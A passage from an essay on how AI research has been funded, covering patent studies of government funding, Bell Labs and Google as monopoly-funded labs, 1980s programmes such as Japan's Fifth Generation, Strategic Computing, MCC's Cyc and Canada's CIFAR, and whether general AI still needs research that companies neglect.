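All five dashes fall on university work. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), for instance, came from a German university and a Swiss research institute. An employer's name doesn't settle who paid for a project, so these entries aren't marked "public". Universities also take money from companies and charities, as backpropagation shows. "Mixed" doesn't always include public money either, since training from human preferences combined charitable and corporate funds.

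Some of the money came from a market unrelated to AI. Nvidia funded the development of its graphics chips mainly by selling them to video game players, and AlexNet was later trained on two of those chips. Like an intermediate product, the games market paid for better AI hardware without anyone having to believe in general AI.

### What the patents show

Eleven famous ideas are a small, hand-picked sample. *The direction of technical change in AI* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) covers 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. About 3% had direct government funding, and another 28% cited a government-funded patent. That total is close to the figure for all fields. The American think tank ITIF (2020) reports a finding that 28% of US patents in 2017 relied on government-funded research. ITIF's figure also counts patents that cite government-funded papers, so AI might be somewhat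 above average on the same definition.

Iori and colleagues wanted to measure a patent's long-term influence, which an ordinary citation count can miss. They joined the patents into a network and counted the chains of citations, running from the oldest patents to the newest, that pass through each one. The number of chains is

routes leading into the patent × routes leading out of it

Iori and colleagues count the citation chains that pass through a patent. A patent with three routes in and four routes out lies on 12 chains. They illustrate the method with two patents on hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that transformed speech recognition in the 1980s. Each patent has fewer than 200 citations after thirty years, although today's voice assistants build on the work.

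Government-funded patents typically appeared in about three times as many chains as otherwise similar patents, and patents owned by government agencies appeared in nearly ten times as many. The advantage was largest near the start of the network and shrank by about 6% with each further step. On these estimates, it would disappear after roughly 30 steps, which fits the view that public money matters most when a field is young.

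Governments might have funded areas that were going to do well anyway. To check this, Iori and colleagues paired each government-funded patent with an unfunded one of the same technical type and from a similar point in the network, and found that the funded patents' advantage grew. In a second test, they used differences in funding that they could predict from military research, since defence budgets depend more on geopolitics than on the prospects of AI. The estimated effect was still positive, but absurdly large. Taken literally, government funding multiplies the number of chains through a patent by nearly 10²⁰, which is more than the number of chains in the whole network. At most, this second test supports the claim that the effect is positive.

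The result also depends on counting chains of citations. When the researchers counted ordinary citations instead, government backing generally had a negative effect. There is a good case for preferring chains, because basic research often exerts its influence through several generations of later work. But someone who doubts the value of public funding could reasonably point to the ordinary citation counts.

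Patents can also give a misleading picture of where an idea came from. Bell Labs and IBM owned the two hidden Markov patents, but the National Research Council credits the first use of these models to recognise continuous speech to DARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s. James Baker did that work with his wife Janet while they were graduate students. They then moved to IBM, left because it seemed reluctant to sell simpler systems, joined a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, and in 1982 founded their own firm, Dragon Systems. Dragon survived on custom projects, products and government contracts until it launched a successful dictation program in 1997. This history can't sensibly be classed as either public or corporate.

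A small number of government-funded patents may matter a great deal in other fields too. In *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that patents funded by the government but owned privately made up only about 2% of all patents in the postwar American economy, yet accounted for roughly 20% of medium-term ups and downs in productivity and economic growth.

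In *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025) estimated more directly how changes in public funding affect AI patenting. They trained a program on 2,064 hand-labelled patents and used it to find AI patents filed in Europe between 2003 and 2021. They then compared regions, again using military research to isolate changes in public spending that had little to do with a region's strength in AI. A 10% rise in total public research spending led to 2.7% more AI patents per person. At that rate, doubling the spending would produce about 21% more.

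So public money seems to add to AI research instead of only replacing money that companies would have spent. But the study can't show whether the extra patents contained important ideas. About half of the AI patents in the training sample concerned computer vision and about a third speech recognition, so most were probably narrow AI. The study also measures the effect of somewhat more or less public money, not the effect of removing it entirely.

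Measures based on patents and papers miss the knowledge that researchers take with them when they change jobs. Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg (2024), in *How to Track the Economic Impact of Public Investments in AI*, propose following researchers' careers from universities into companies. Their pilot study in Ohio suggests that AI research affects a wide range of industries and raises wages. Ilya Sutskever, for example, helped to build AlexNet as a student in Toronto, then took what he had learned to Google and later to OpenAI, which he co-founded.

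### Would someone else have paid?

The Navy helped pay for backpropagation, but researchers would very likely have had the method at about the same time without that money. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of it, and both had written about their work by 1985.

It is less clear what would have happened without any public support for universities. Le Cun, then a doctoral student in Paris, might have had no place to work either. Suppose three groups are close to a discovery, and each has an even chance of carrying on without public money. If those chances are independent, at least one group will carry on 87.5% of the time. If all three depend on the same kind of university budget, so that they all stop or all continue, the figure falls to 50%. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that a particular grant was unnecessary,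 but much weaker evidence that public research as a whole was unnecessary.

Without a grant, an idea might still have been discovered, but later. A grant speeds up a discovery by a few months if two other groups are that far behind, and perhaps by decades if nobody else is working on the problem. Public funding could therefore have made general AI arrive much sooner, even if it would eventually have arrived without that funding.

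IBM's loss of interest around 1960 is one of the better arguments that public money was necessary, at least for a time. IBM had the computers, the staff and an early start, but still decided against broad support for AI. It is hard to see which other company would have paid for a decade of open-ended research. In speech recognition, however, DARPA ended its 1970s programme after five years, and IBM was among the companies that continued the work. Research is safer with more than one kind of funder, because the government and companies don't always stop funding it at the same time.

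The case that public funding was necessary is stronger for some kinds of shared data than for methods. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes the research as conceived, carried out and funded inside a company laboratory. Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann of the University of Chicago argue that AlphaFold would have been impossible without decades of federally funded research, which helped build the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures.

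These accounts are compatible. DeepMind paid for the program, which was trained on structures that scientists elsewhere had worked out and given away. A drug company would often have had good reason to keep a valuable structure secret, so it is hard to imagine competing companies building the same collection. A large internet company, by contrast, could have assembled something like ImageNet from its own photographs, though it would have had less reason to make it public.

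### Research paid for by monopolies

Bell Labs is an awkward example of research driven by business incentives, because its parent AT&T had a protected telephone monopoly for most of the twentieth century. Regulators let AT&T recover research costs through telephone bills, which customers had little choice about paying, so the arrangement worked somewhat like a tax. When Shannon wrote about chess at Bell Labs in 1950, AT&T had little reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper telephone company.

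The convolutional network fits this explanation less well. Le Cun and his colleagues published it in 1989, five years after the government broke up AT&T, when the company faced competition in long-distance calls. There was also an obvious customer for a system that could read zip codes. But the laboratory still had the reputation, equipment and working habits it had built with the monopoly's money, so both monopoly funding and commercial incentives contributed to the result.

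Google was in a similar position when its researchers designed the transformer. Its search business was so dominant that an American court ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. But regulators didn't set Google's prices or add a charge for research to anyone's bill. Google chose to spend its profits on this research, and better language technology could improve its search engine, translator and advertising. The transformer is therefore a good example of a profit-seeking company doing important research, but it doesn't show what a company can afford in a highly competitive market.

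Corporate research is better evidence that companies can produce basic ideas than that competition makes them do it. Monopolists may have less reason to invent, as Arrow argued, but they can also have more money and patience for research, as Bell Labs and Google suggest.

### The universities' case

Willett and Hoffmann call federal research investment "an essential ingredient" of American dominance in AI. They wrote their article, first published in *Fortune*, to oppose cuts at the agencies that fund much of American university research. Their departments have an obvious interest in the answer, which is a reason to check their claims but not to reject them.

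They write that generative AI "sprouted from NSF-funded fundamental university research" (NSF is the National Science Foundation). They don't name a grant, and the confirmed funding for the eleven contributions gives the claim little support. The Navy, the Air Force, a charity, AT&T and Google all paid for central contributions. The NSF's only confirmed role is as a minor supporter of Rosenblatt's wider programme, although it may well have funded some of the contributions whose funders are unconfirmed. It would be more accurate to credit publicly funded research in several countries, along with company research.

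Another of their comparisons misleadingly sets annual returns of 25–40% on federally funded research against 15–27% for the best venture capital funds. The first range presumably includes benefits to the whole economy, whereas the second includes only investors' profit. Privately funded research also benefits people other than its investors, so the figures can't show that public research is the better investment.

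Companies have the opposite interest, because a firm that presents its success as entirely its own work has a better argument for keeping the profits and resisting conditions on how it uses them. Contracts, acknowledgements and dates are better evidence of who paid than either side's publicity.

### The move to companies after 2017

Since about 2017, companies have produced most of the best-known advances in AI, including the transformer and much of the work on training from human preferences. Chesterman and Loy agree that the centre of AI research has moved decisively from universities to private laboratories. They attribute this to the data, computing power and skilled staff that the work now requires. As administrators at the National University of Singapore, they had little reason to exaggerate the change.

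Governments kept funding AI research, but private money grew much faster. Combined AI research funding from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation grew from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week*. Willett and Hoffmann put total federal spending on AI research at well under $4 billion a year, while Evgenidis and colleagues put it slightly above $4 billion. Even the higher figure is about 1.4% of what American private investors put into AI in 2025.

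Public money still paid for much of the published research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, collected the funders named in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51% of the papers named a public or non-profit funder, about 10% named a company, and the rest named no funder. The corporate share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among company-funded papers, 12% met the study's threshold for heavy citation, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of those with none.

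These figures understate what companies do. Company researchers have no need to name their employer as a funder, so many company papers probably count as having no funder. The database also lacked papers from NeurIPS, the conference where AlexNet, the transformer and the 2017 work on human preferences appeared. Companies can also publish less when they have more to keep secret, which might explain part of the fall after 2020.

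The advances since 2017 are better evidence for business incentives than anything earlier, because companies paid for the work and their own researchers came up with the decisive ideas. Those researchers still built on attention, backpropagation and other published university research. Companies also hired many of them from universities, so governments still paid to train some of the people who made the companies' discoveries.

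## What did earlier joint research programmes achieve?

Most of the public money behind today's AI reached researchers through individual grants. Supporters of joint funding usually want governments, universities and companies to agree on a goal and share the work instead. Japan's government tried this in 1982 with the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Americans, afraid of losing another industry to Japan, soon responded with two programmes. The Strategic Computing Initiative was public, while the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) belonged to a group of competing companies. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity with public and private income, began a far smaller programme on neural networks.

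| Programme | Aim | Money | Partners | Technical bet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982 to early 1990s | Computers that reason with large stores of knowledge | About ¥54bn ($417m) | Trade ministry and computer makers | Logic programming on parallel computers | Working machines that few people used |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence, starting with military uses | $1.0bn | Defence department, universities and companies | Expert systems on much faster computers | Faster computers, but no machine intelligence |
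| MCC, US, conceived in 1982, and its Cyc project, at MCC from 1984 to 1994 | Keeping American firms ahead, and in Cyc's case giving computers common sense | $500,000 from each founder to join, with much higher running costs | Ten computer and chip companies at first | In Cyc, facts and rules that people wrote by hand | A huge collection of facts with little outside use |
| CIFAR's neural-network programme, Canada, from 2004 | Understanding how brains and machines learn to perceive | Probably C$0.5m a year or less | A charity and university researchers | Networks with many layers that learn from data | Methods and people that helped start deep learning |

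### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had helped the country's companies succeed in steel, cars and consumer electronics, and wanted to do the same in computers. It also wanted to answer critics who accused Japan of copying the Americans, according to the computer scientist Carl Hewitt in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009). The ministry and the manufacturers set up a central laboratory, ICOT, and the manufacturers lent it staff. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers. Another estimate is slightly higher in yen but only about $320 million, because the exchange rate moved so much during the project. IBM spent several times either amount on research and development in 1982 alone.

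ICOT based its technical approach on logic programming. A logic program is a list of facts and rules, and the computer runs it by searching for a proof. If the facts are that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and a rule defines a grandmother, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother without instructions on how to search. ICOT hoped that many processors could work on different parts of a proof at once, so that AI software written as logic programs could use parallel computers.

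Logic programming and parallel computing didn't fit together as well as ICOT hoped. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails, which is hard to organise across hundreds of processors. ICOT therefore changed to what *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) calls "committed choice", in which the program takes the first rule whose opening test succeeds and drops the alternatives. Programs in ICOT's new language, KL1, ran well in parallel, but a program that can't go back may miss a proof that exists, so ICOT had given up part of what made logic attractive for AI.

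Japan's Fifth Generation project met its target for speed. A typical workstation at the start of the project made about 100,000 logical inferences a second. The planners wanted at least 100 million, and the finished system made 150 million. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to invent expert systems, evaluated the project with Howard Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). They found that it had produced its applications only as demonstrations. The manufacturers became disenchanted because there was little their customers would buy and because the whole system depended on an unusual programming language. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun got faster every year and eventually overtook the project's special machines.

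ICOT judged its own project much more favourably. Its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes its machine, with about 1,000 processors, as the most powerful in the world for processing symbols. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, also praised the technical results. Shapiro's *Report* (1992) is more useful evidence, because a language he invented while visiting ICOT had inspired the change of direction. He thought ICOT had reached its technological goals and shown that its approach was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives. He thought this was mainly because ICOT had developed the applications in "an artificial setup", when the people who needed them should have developed them.

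ICOT produced work on parallel computers, databases and automated theorem proving, and trained a generation of Japanese researchers in skills the country had lacked. That is a reasonable return on $417 million, but the project did not bring general AI noticeably closer.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA set out the American government's reply in October 1983 in *Strategic Computing*, a plan for applying recent advances in computing to critical problems in defence. Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, also called *Strategic Computing* (2002), gives its total cost as $1,000,417,775.68.

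DARPA wanted to advance a whole field at once. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid with machine intelligence at the top. Better manufacturing would lead to better chips, then to faster computers, and then to better AI software. The final machine would carry out ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. In the meantime, DARPA promised the Air Force an assistant for pilots, the Army a vehicle that could drive itself and the Navy a system for managing air battles.

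Companies received about 60% of Strategic Computing's funding, according to the National Research Council, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. Including the programme, federal spending on AI research totalled $274 million in 1988, of which 69% went to applied research. Without the programme, the applied share was 46%. A government programme that involves universities and companies can therefore make a field's research more applied, which is the opposite of what most supporters of joint funding want.

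Computers got much faster, but AI software didn't keep up. Researchers could write a program for one military job, but couldn't build the general-purpose expert systems that DARPA had expected. Stephen Squires, who ran the work on computer design, at first put some of his own budget into software and required new machines to run real applications. By 1991, according to Roland, Squires had given up on machine intelligence and was pursuing speed for its own sake. DARPA split hardware and software into separate offices that year, which broke up the pyramid.

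More processors couldn't fix the software's problems, because most logical reasoning goes step by step. If half of a program's steps have to wait for earlier ones, even a thousand processors can't make it more than twice as fast. Neural networks suit parallel computers much better, and DARPA became interested in them in the late 1980s, but its interest faded before the programme ended. DARPA was right that AI would need parallel computing, but it spent most of its effort on a kind of AI that couldn't make good use of it.

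Poor management made things worse. *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review in Issues in Science and Technology of Roland and Shiman's book, highlights their finding that DARPA tried at least eight management schemes. Alic still thinks calling the programme a failure would be misleading, because its aims were so varied and some results might take decades to appear. Few civilian products had appeared by then. About 90% of the parallel computers from Thinking Machines, one of DARPA's favoured suppliers, went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

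Some of the programme's cheaper work had longer-lasting effects. Each year, DARPA tested speech-recognition systems from laboratories in several countries on shared material. The laboratories could see which methods worked and quickly copied them, although the National Research Council notes that this may have narrowed the range of methods people tried. The Army's vehicle contributed to later research on driverless cars. A program for planning military transport was very useful in the 1991 Gulf War, and its supporters say it saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years.

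### MCC and Cyc

Ten American companies, including Motorola and Digital Equipment, founded MCC in the belief that pooling their research money would make it go further. Each paid $500,000 to join, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, and received shares in MCC. Competitors who cooperate can break laws against price-fixing and cartels, so in 1984 Congress passed an act that reduced the legal risk of joint research. MCC grew to about 400 people.

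A consortium like this should reduce the spillover problem, since a discovery that helps a rival is less of a loss if the rival has paid for part of it. But joint funding doesn't make the members more patient. To earn a 15% return on the hypothetical fifteen-year project described earlier, MCC's members would together have had to capture about 81% of its value. Customers and companies outside the group would usually get more than the remaining 19%.

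MCC did support one very long project. Douglas Lenat, a professor at Stanford, wanted to teach a computer the things everyone knows, such as that people are smaller than houses and live in them. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* recounts that he feared this would take more than a lifetime with half a dozen graduate students, so he moved to MCC in 1984 and started Cyc there. Cyc is a good example of what joint funding can do, because the work was too big for a university group and too far from a product for most companies.

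Lenat's staff wrote the knowledge by hand in a logical language. Suppose Cyc contains the facts that a kitchen is part of a house, and that a person in part of a building is in the building. Given that Fred is in his kitchen, it can infer that Fred is in a house. But people know an enormous number of such things, most of them with exceptions, and someone had to enter each one. Cyc provided no evidence against McCarthy's warning about ever larger collections of rules. Academics found it difficult to use, and its makers didn't enter it in public tests that would have compared it with rival systems. Language models later learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without hand-written rules.

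In 1990 MCC appointed a new chairman, and under him it decided that its technology was good but wasn't earning its members enough. It concentrated on spinning off companies, then concluded that it was neglecting research and went back to joint projects (Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*). Cyc became a separate company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Ten years was an unusually long time for a group of companies to wait, but MCC's turn to spin-offs suggests that it was still under pressure to earn its members a return, even though they had pooled their money.

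### A small programme in Canada

In 2004 most AI researchers considered neural networks a dead end, and people who worked on them had trouble getting papers accepted. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped make backpropagation popular in the 1980s, led CIFAR's programme on neural networks. CIFAR had no plan for building an intelligent machine, and Hinton brought in people he thought worth talking to, including Yann Le Cun, by then at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal.

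CIFAR's programme paid mainly for meetings and for some of its members' time. By most accounts it cost half a million Canadian dollars a year or less, so ten years of it would have cost about 1/200 as much as Strategic Computing. This comparison understates the full cost of the research, because universities paid the researchers' salaries and other funders paid for most of the work.

In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues found a way to train networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time, which revived interest in such networks. Hinton's students soon used them to improve speech recognition. In 2012 Hinton and two students built AlexNet, whose results persuaded much of the field that the approach worked. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The programme didn't produce general AI either, but today's systems descend from the methods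 its members kept working on, and not from the main technical approaches of the three larger programmes.

Its small size can't explain this by itself, since many small groups with unfashionable ideas have achieved very little, including most of those at the early AGI workshops. But a small budget did make it easy to back an unpopular idea. If the researchers were wrong, CIFAR would lose only a few million dollars, and no minister or general would have to explain the failure.

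Patience is a better explanation, because CIFAR required researchers to deliver less along the way than Strategic Computing or the Fifth Generation did. DARPA's contractors on Strategic Computing had to meet public milestones for military systems, while Hinton's group could spend years on a method that still performed worse than its rivals. The length of the programmes doesn't explain the difference, since AlexNet appeared eight years into the Canadian programme and the other two both lasted longer than that.

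The choice of people clearly mattered, but good choices are easier to recognise after those people have won prizes. Japan and the US had also recruited very able people. CIFAR may have had an advantage because it chose a leader and let him choose the colleagues and the problems, so it didn't have to decide in advance which technical approach was right. It had known Hinton since at least 1987, when an earlier CIFAR programme helped bring him from the US to Toronto.

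The programme also had a good deal of luck. AlexNet needed cheap graphics chips and millions of labelled photographs, and neither came from CIFAR. It didn't use the layer-by-layer method of 2006, which turned out to be mostly unnecessary. The same group with the same patience would probably have made no progress in 1984, when computers were far too slow. In 2011 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, outside the programme, won a traffic-sign recognition contest with networks trained on graphics chips. Without CIFAR, deep learning would probably have come a little later and from a different mix of people.

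### What AGI researchers expected money to do

The people trying to build general AI in 2009 had their own views on large programmes. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, that year's conference on AGI. Eleven were in academia, six of them PhD students. Eight did research at companies or independent organisations, one was an administrator at a nonprofit, and one was a patent attorney. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones:

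- passing the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to pass for a human
- solving problems as well as a child in third grade, at about eight or nine years old
- doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize
- going beyond the human level

They gave dates first with no large increase in funding, and then on the assumption that AGI research received $100 billion a year.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020 without extra funding, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents agreed that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the other milestones, but disagreed on the order of those. Some expected AI to produce Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, because to pass for a human it would also have to fake boredom, emotion and irrationality.

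*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that the prospect of $100 billion a year in funding changed respondents' estimates by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Others thought that new tools would take time to mature regardless of spending, or that the money would go to the wrong projects. Several expected the money to slow research down by turning scholars into administrators and fundraisers. Some cited the Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that failed because it followed a single approach, and several preferred modest grants for many groups to a Manhattan Project.

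The survey is weak evidence about the effect of funding. Because of a typing error, some people answered a question about $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so their answers can't show what the larger sum would do. People who attend a conference on AGI are also likely to be unusually optimistic about it. And in a group of 21, each person counts for nearly five percentage points. Goertzel and colleagues thought the doubts about money were sincere, since these researchers had the most to gain from it. That is fair, but researchers outside the mainstream may also have expected most of the $100 billion to go to others.

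In 2025, American private investors put into AI nearly three times the hypothetical $100 billion a year in the survey's question, and the years of heavy spending brought very fast progress. By then a language model had passed a five-minute Turing test, though the survey's organisers had suggested considering a one-hour test. Respondents who thought money would hardly matter seem to have been wrong about the 2020s.

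They may still have been right about 2009. No one then had a method that reliably improved as its users spent more on compute. The transformer came eight years later, and the first scaling laws for language models came eleven years later. Even in early 2016, Sutskever considered ideas more important than computers. Money seems to have had a large effect once there was a method to scale up, and much less before.

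A rich funder in 2009 could perhaps have brought AlexNet forward by two or three years, because backpropagation, convolutional networks and programmable graphics chips already existed. But the funder would have had to choose neural networks. When asked which technical approach would work, a majority of the experts surveyed preferred to combine several, and probability theory got the most support of any single approach. A committee of these experts would probably not have spent the money on training one kind of network at enormous scale.

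### One approach or many?

One respondent proposed a way round this in a blog post also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). The respondent thought that AGI might cost less than $500 million if the right people ran the project, but that a government couldn't tell who those people were. The post therefore recommended that the government spend $2–4 billion over ten years, starting several teams on $10–30 million each and moving money towards those with the best results.

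Testing several approaches before choosing one can help if the tests are better than guessing. Suppose a funder has $1 billion and ten possible approaches, of which only one can work, and that one needs $500 million to finish. Putting all the money into one approach chosen at random gives a 10% chance of success, while splitting it equally gives no chance, because each approach gets only $100 million. But the funder could spend $20 million testing each approach and put the remaining $800 million into the most promising. The chance of success is then 50% if the tests pick the right approach half the time, and 10% if they are no better than guessing.

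So the plan depends on how much an early test can reveal. DARPA's tests worked well for speech recognition, where the systems already partly worked and anyone could count the errors. Neural networks would have been much harder to judge fairly, because they did worse than other methods on many problems until computers and datasets were large enough. A competition in 1995 or 2004 might well have eliminated them. The Canadian programme was useful because it kept a few people working on neural networks while other methods did better.

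A funder can follow both lessons by moving most of its money to whatever is working and keeping a small part for approaches that aren't working yet. The large programmes of the 1980s mostly failed to keep that small part, and the mistake spread once they attracted outside investment. Strategic Computing drew in venture capital and start-ups that made specialised AI computers, and that industry collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up.

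### How much can a few programmes prove?

The failures of the Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and Cyc are good evidence against the way they tried to build general AI, but much weaker evidence about who should fund it. The three projects were not independent, since they all began within about two years of each other, partly in response to the same fears, and relied mainly on people writing explicit rules or logic for a machine to reason with. The private expert-system companies that went bankrupt had used the same method in the same decade.

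These programmes also weren't good tests of joint funding for basic research. The Fifth Generation was meant to help an industry, Strategic Computing was meant to produce military systems, and MCC's members expected a return. Only the Canadian programme was mainly basic research, and it would get far less attention if its members had failed.

Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023, and a later analysis used 27.5 cases from it to estimate how often the US government controlled the first version of a technology. Control meant being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment, including in joint projects with companies. For government control, the laser scored 0, the first synthetic virus scored 1, and the electronic computer, which several groups developed, scored 0.33.

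| Technologies | Number of cases | Share under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 19% |
| High cost (over $1bn, scaled to today's economy) | 8 | 38% |
| Low to medium cost | 19.5 | 24% |

General AI is expensive, and the US and China treat it as a contest, so both comparisons suggest a somewhat higher chance of government control than 28%. But they rest on very few cases. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 47%, and two more government-controlled technologies from peacetime would have erased the gap between war and peace. The list also leaves out some obvious cases, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and doesn't always date inventions from the same stage of development.

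Control is also different from funding. A technology that depends on publicly funded science would still score 0 here if a company controlled the first version, as the frontier labs do now. The list contains only technologies that somebody succeeded in building, so it can't show whether government programmes fail more often than private ones. It omits both the Fifth Generation's intelligent computer and the products of the expert-system companies that went bankrupt.

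## Does general AI still need research that companies neglect?

Companies now have the most capable AI systems and far more money for AI than public research agencies do. Joint funding is therefore still necessary only if general AI depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, and companies have some reason not to fund the research that would lead to it.

### What company-built systems can do

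Some of the best evidence that company methods are enough comes from mathematics. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of theoretical computer science had assumed. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a computer has to set true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on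 one sphere* (2026).

Some results without a computer-checked proof were withdrawn. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical work on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Progress on unfamiliar puzzles has been just as fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points of that score depended on the software around the model.

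AI research is a more direct test, since a system that could do all of it might find any missing idea itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much of the company's research can be done by its coding agents, which are programs that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Between March and October, the share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%).

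OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give its agents. If researchers stop assigning the tasks that an agent does badly, its success rate will rise even if the agent hasn't improved. But it would be hard to explain all of the near tripling on longer tasks this way.

Some people leading this work expect general AI soon. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. In November, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg. Their forecasts are further apart than they look, because Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI. Hassabis expects such a system in 2028 or 2029. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal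 and full AGI would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

Both founders have an interest in people believing them, and neither forecast settles whether general AI needs a new idea. Hassabis has proposed an unusually good test: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Einstein had to find the question as well as answer it, whereas the mathematical results of 2026 mostly answered questions that people had already posed.

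### Does AGI need a theory of intelligence?

Thórisson argues that the missing discovery is a theory of intelligence. It would have to explain the mechanisms that produce intelligence, cover all of its aspects and make testable predictions. He thinks most existing theories, such as the one in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, barely qualify. He argues that combining and improving techniques won't get far without a good theory. He also compares learning intelligence from text to making a fryer out of a fried egg. He doubts that a system can do it, because text is only a by-product of intelligence.

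Thórisson supported the argument with claims about the AI of 2024. Several of them are now out of date.

| Thórisson's premise | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models as advanced as GPT-4 can't play even tic-tac-toe | Overtaken: the best models solve most of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Models go from input to output in one step, so they don't think | Overtaken: models since o1 reason at length before they answer |
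| Models generalise little, if at all, beyond human-made data | Largely overtaken: they have found proofs and algorithms that nobody had written down |
| Models need massive amounts of human-made content | Still broadly true of the first stage of training |
| Models don't really learn, and nobody can trust them to change after they leave the laboratory | Partly standing: GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in 2025 |
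| Nobody has a complete theory of intelligence | Still true |

The claim about one-step answers was already out of date when he made it, because OpenAI had released an early version of o1 two months earlier.

His point about human-made data has held up better. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, finds no definitive evidence that AI-generated text can fully replace human text in the first stage of training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Training on AI-generated text alone has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks. According to one set of projections, the supply of human text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Labs can partly work around this with reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but doesn't need people to write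 them. A shortage of text would also give every lab a strong commercial reason to look for ways to train models on less of it.

The premises that still hold don't show that the theory has to come first. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines in 1824, and he developed it by thinking about engines that already worked. Thórisson wrote that "without good theories, little to no progress can be made", but progress over the past two years has refuted this. He could make the weaker claim that progress without them will stop short of general AI. That may be true, but he names no specific achievement that would prove him wrong.

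His argument also depends on companies neglecting the theory, and his own example counts against it. He considers Pei Wang's theory of intelligence one of the most complete, and it comes with working software, but it never caught on in mainstream AI. The scholarly society that twice turned down Wang's workshop was part of that mainstream, so researchers with unfashionable theories had trouble long before the frontier labs existed.

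Famous researchers who want to try a new approach can now raise private money, as Sutskever did for SSI. Companies still neglect less famous people with stranger ideas. The next Hinton may well be among them, but some other funders would also fail to recognise that person.

### Problems without an answer key

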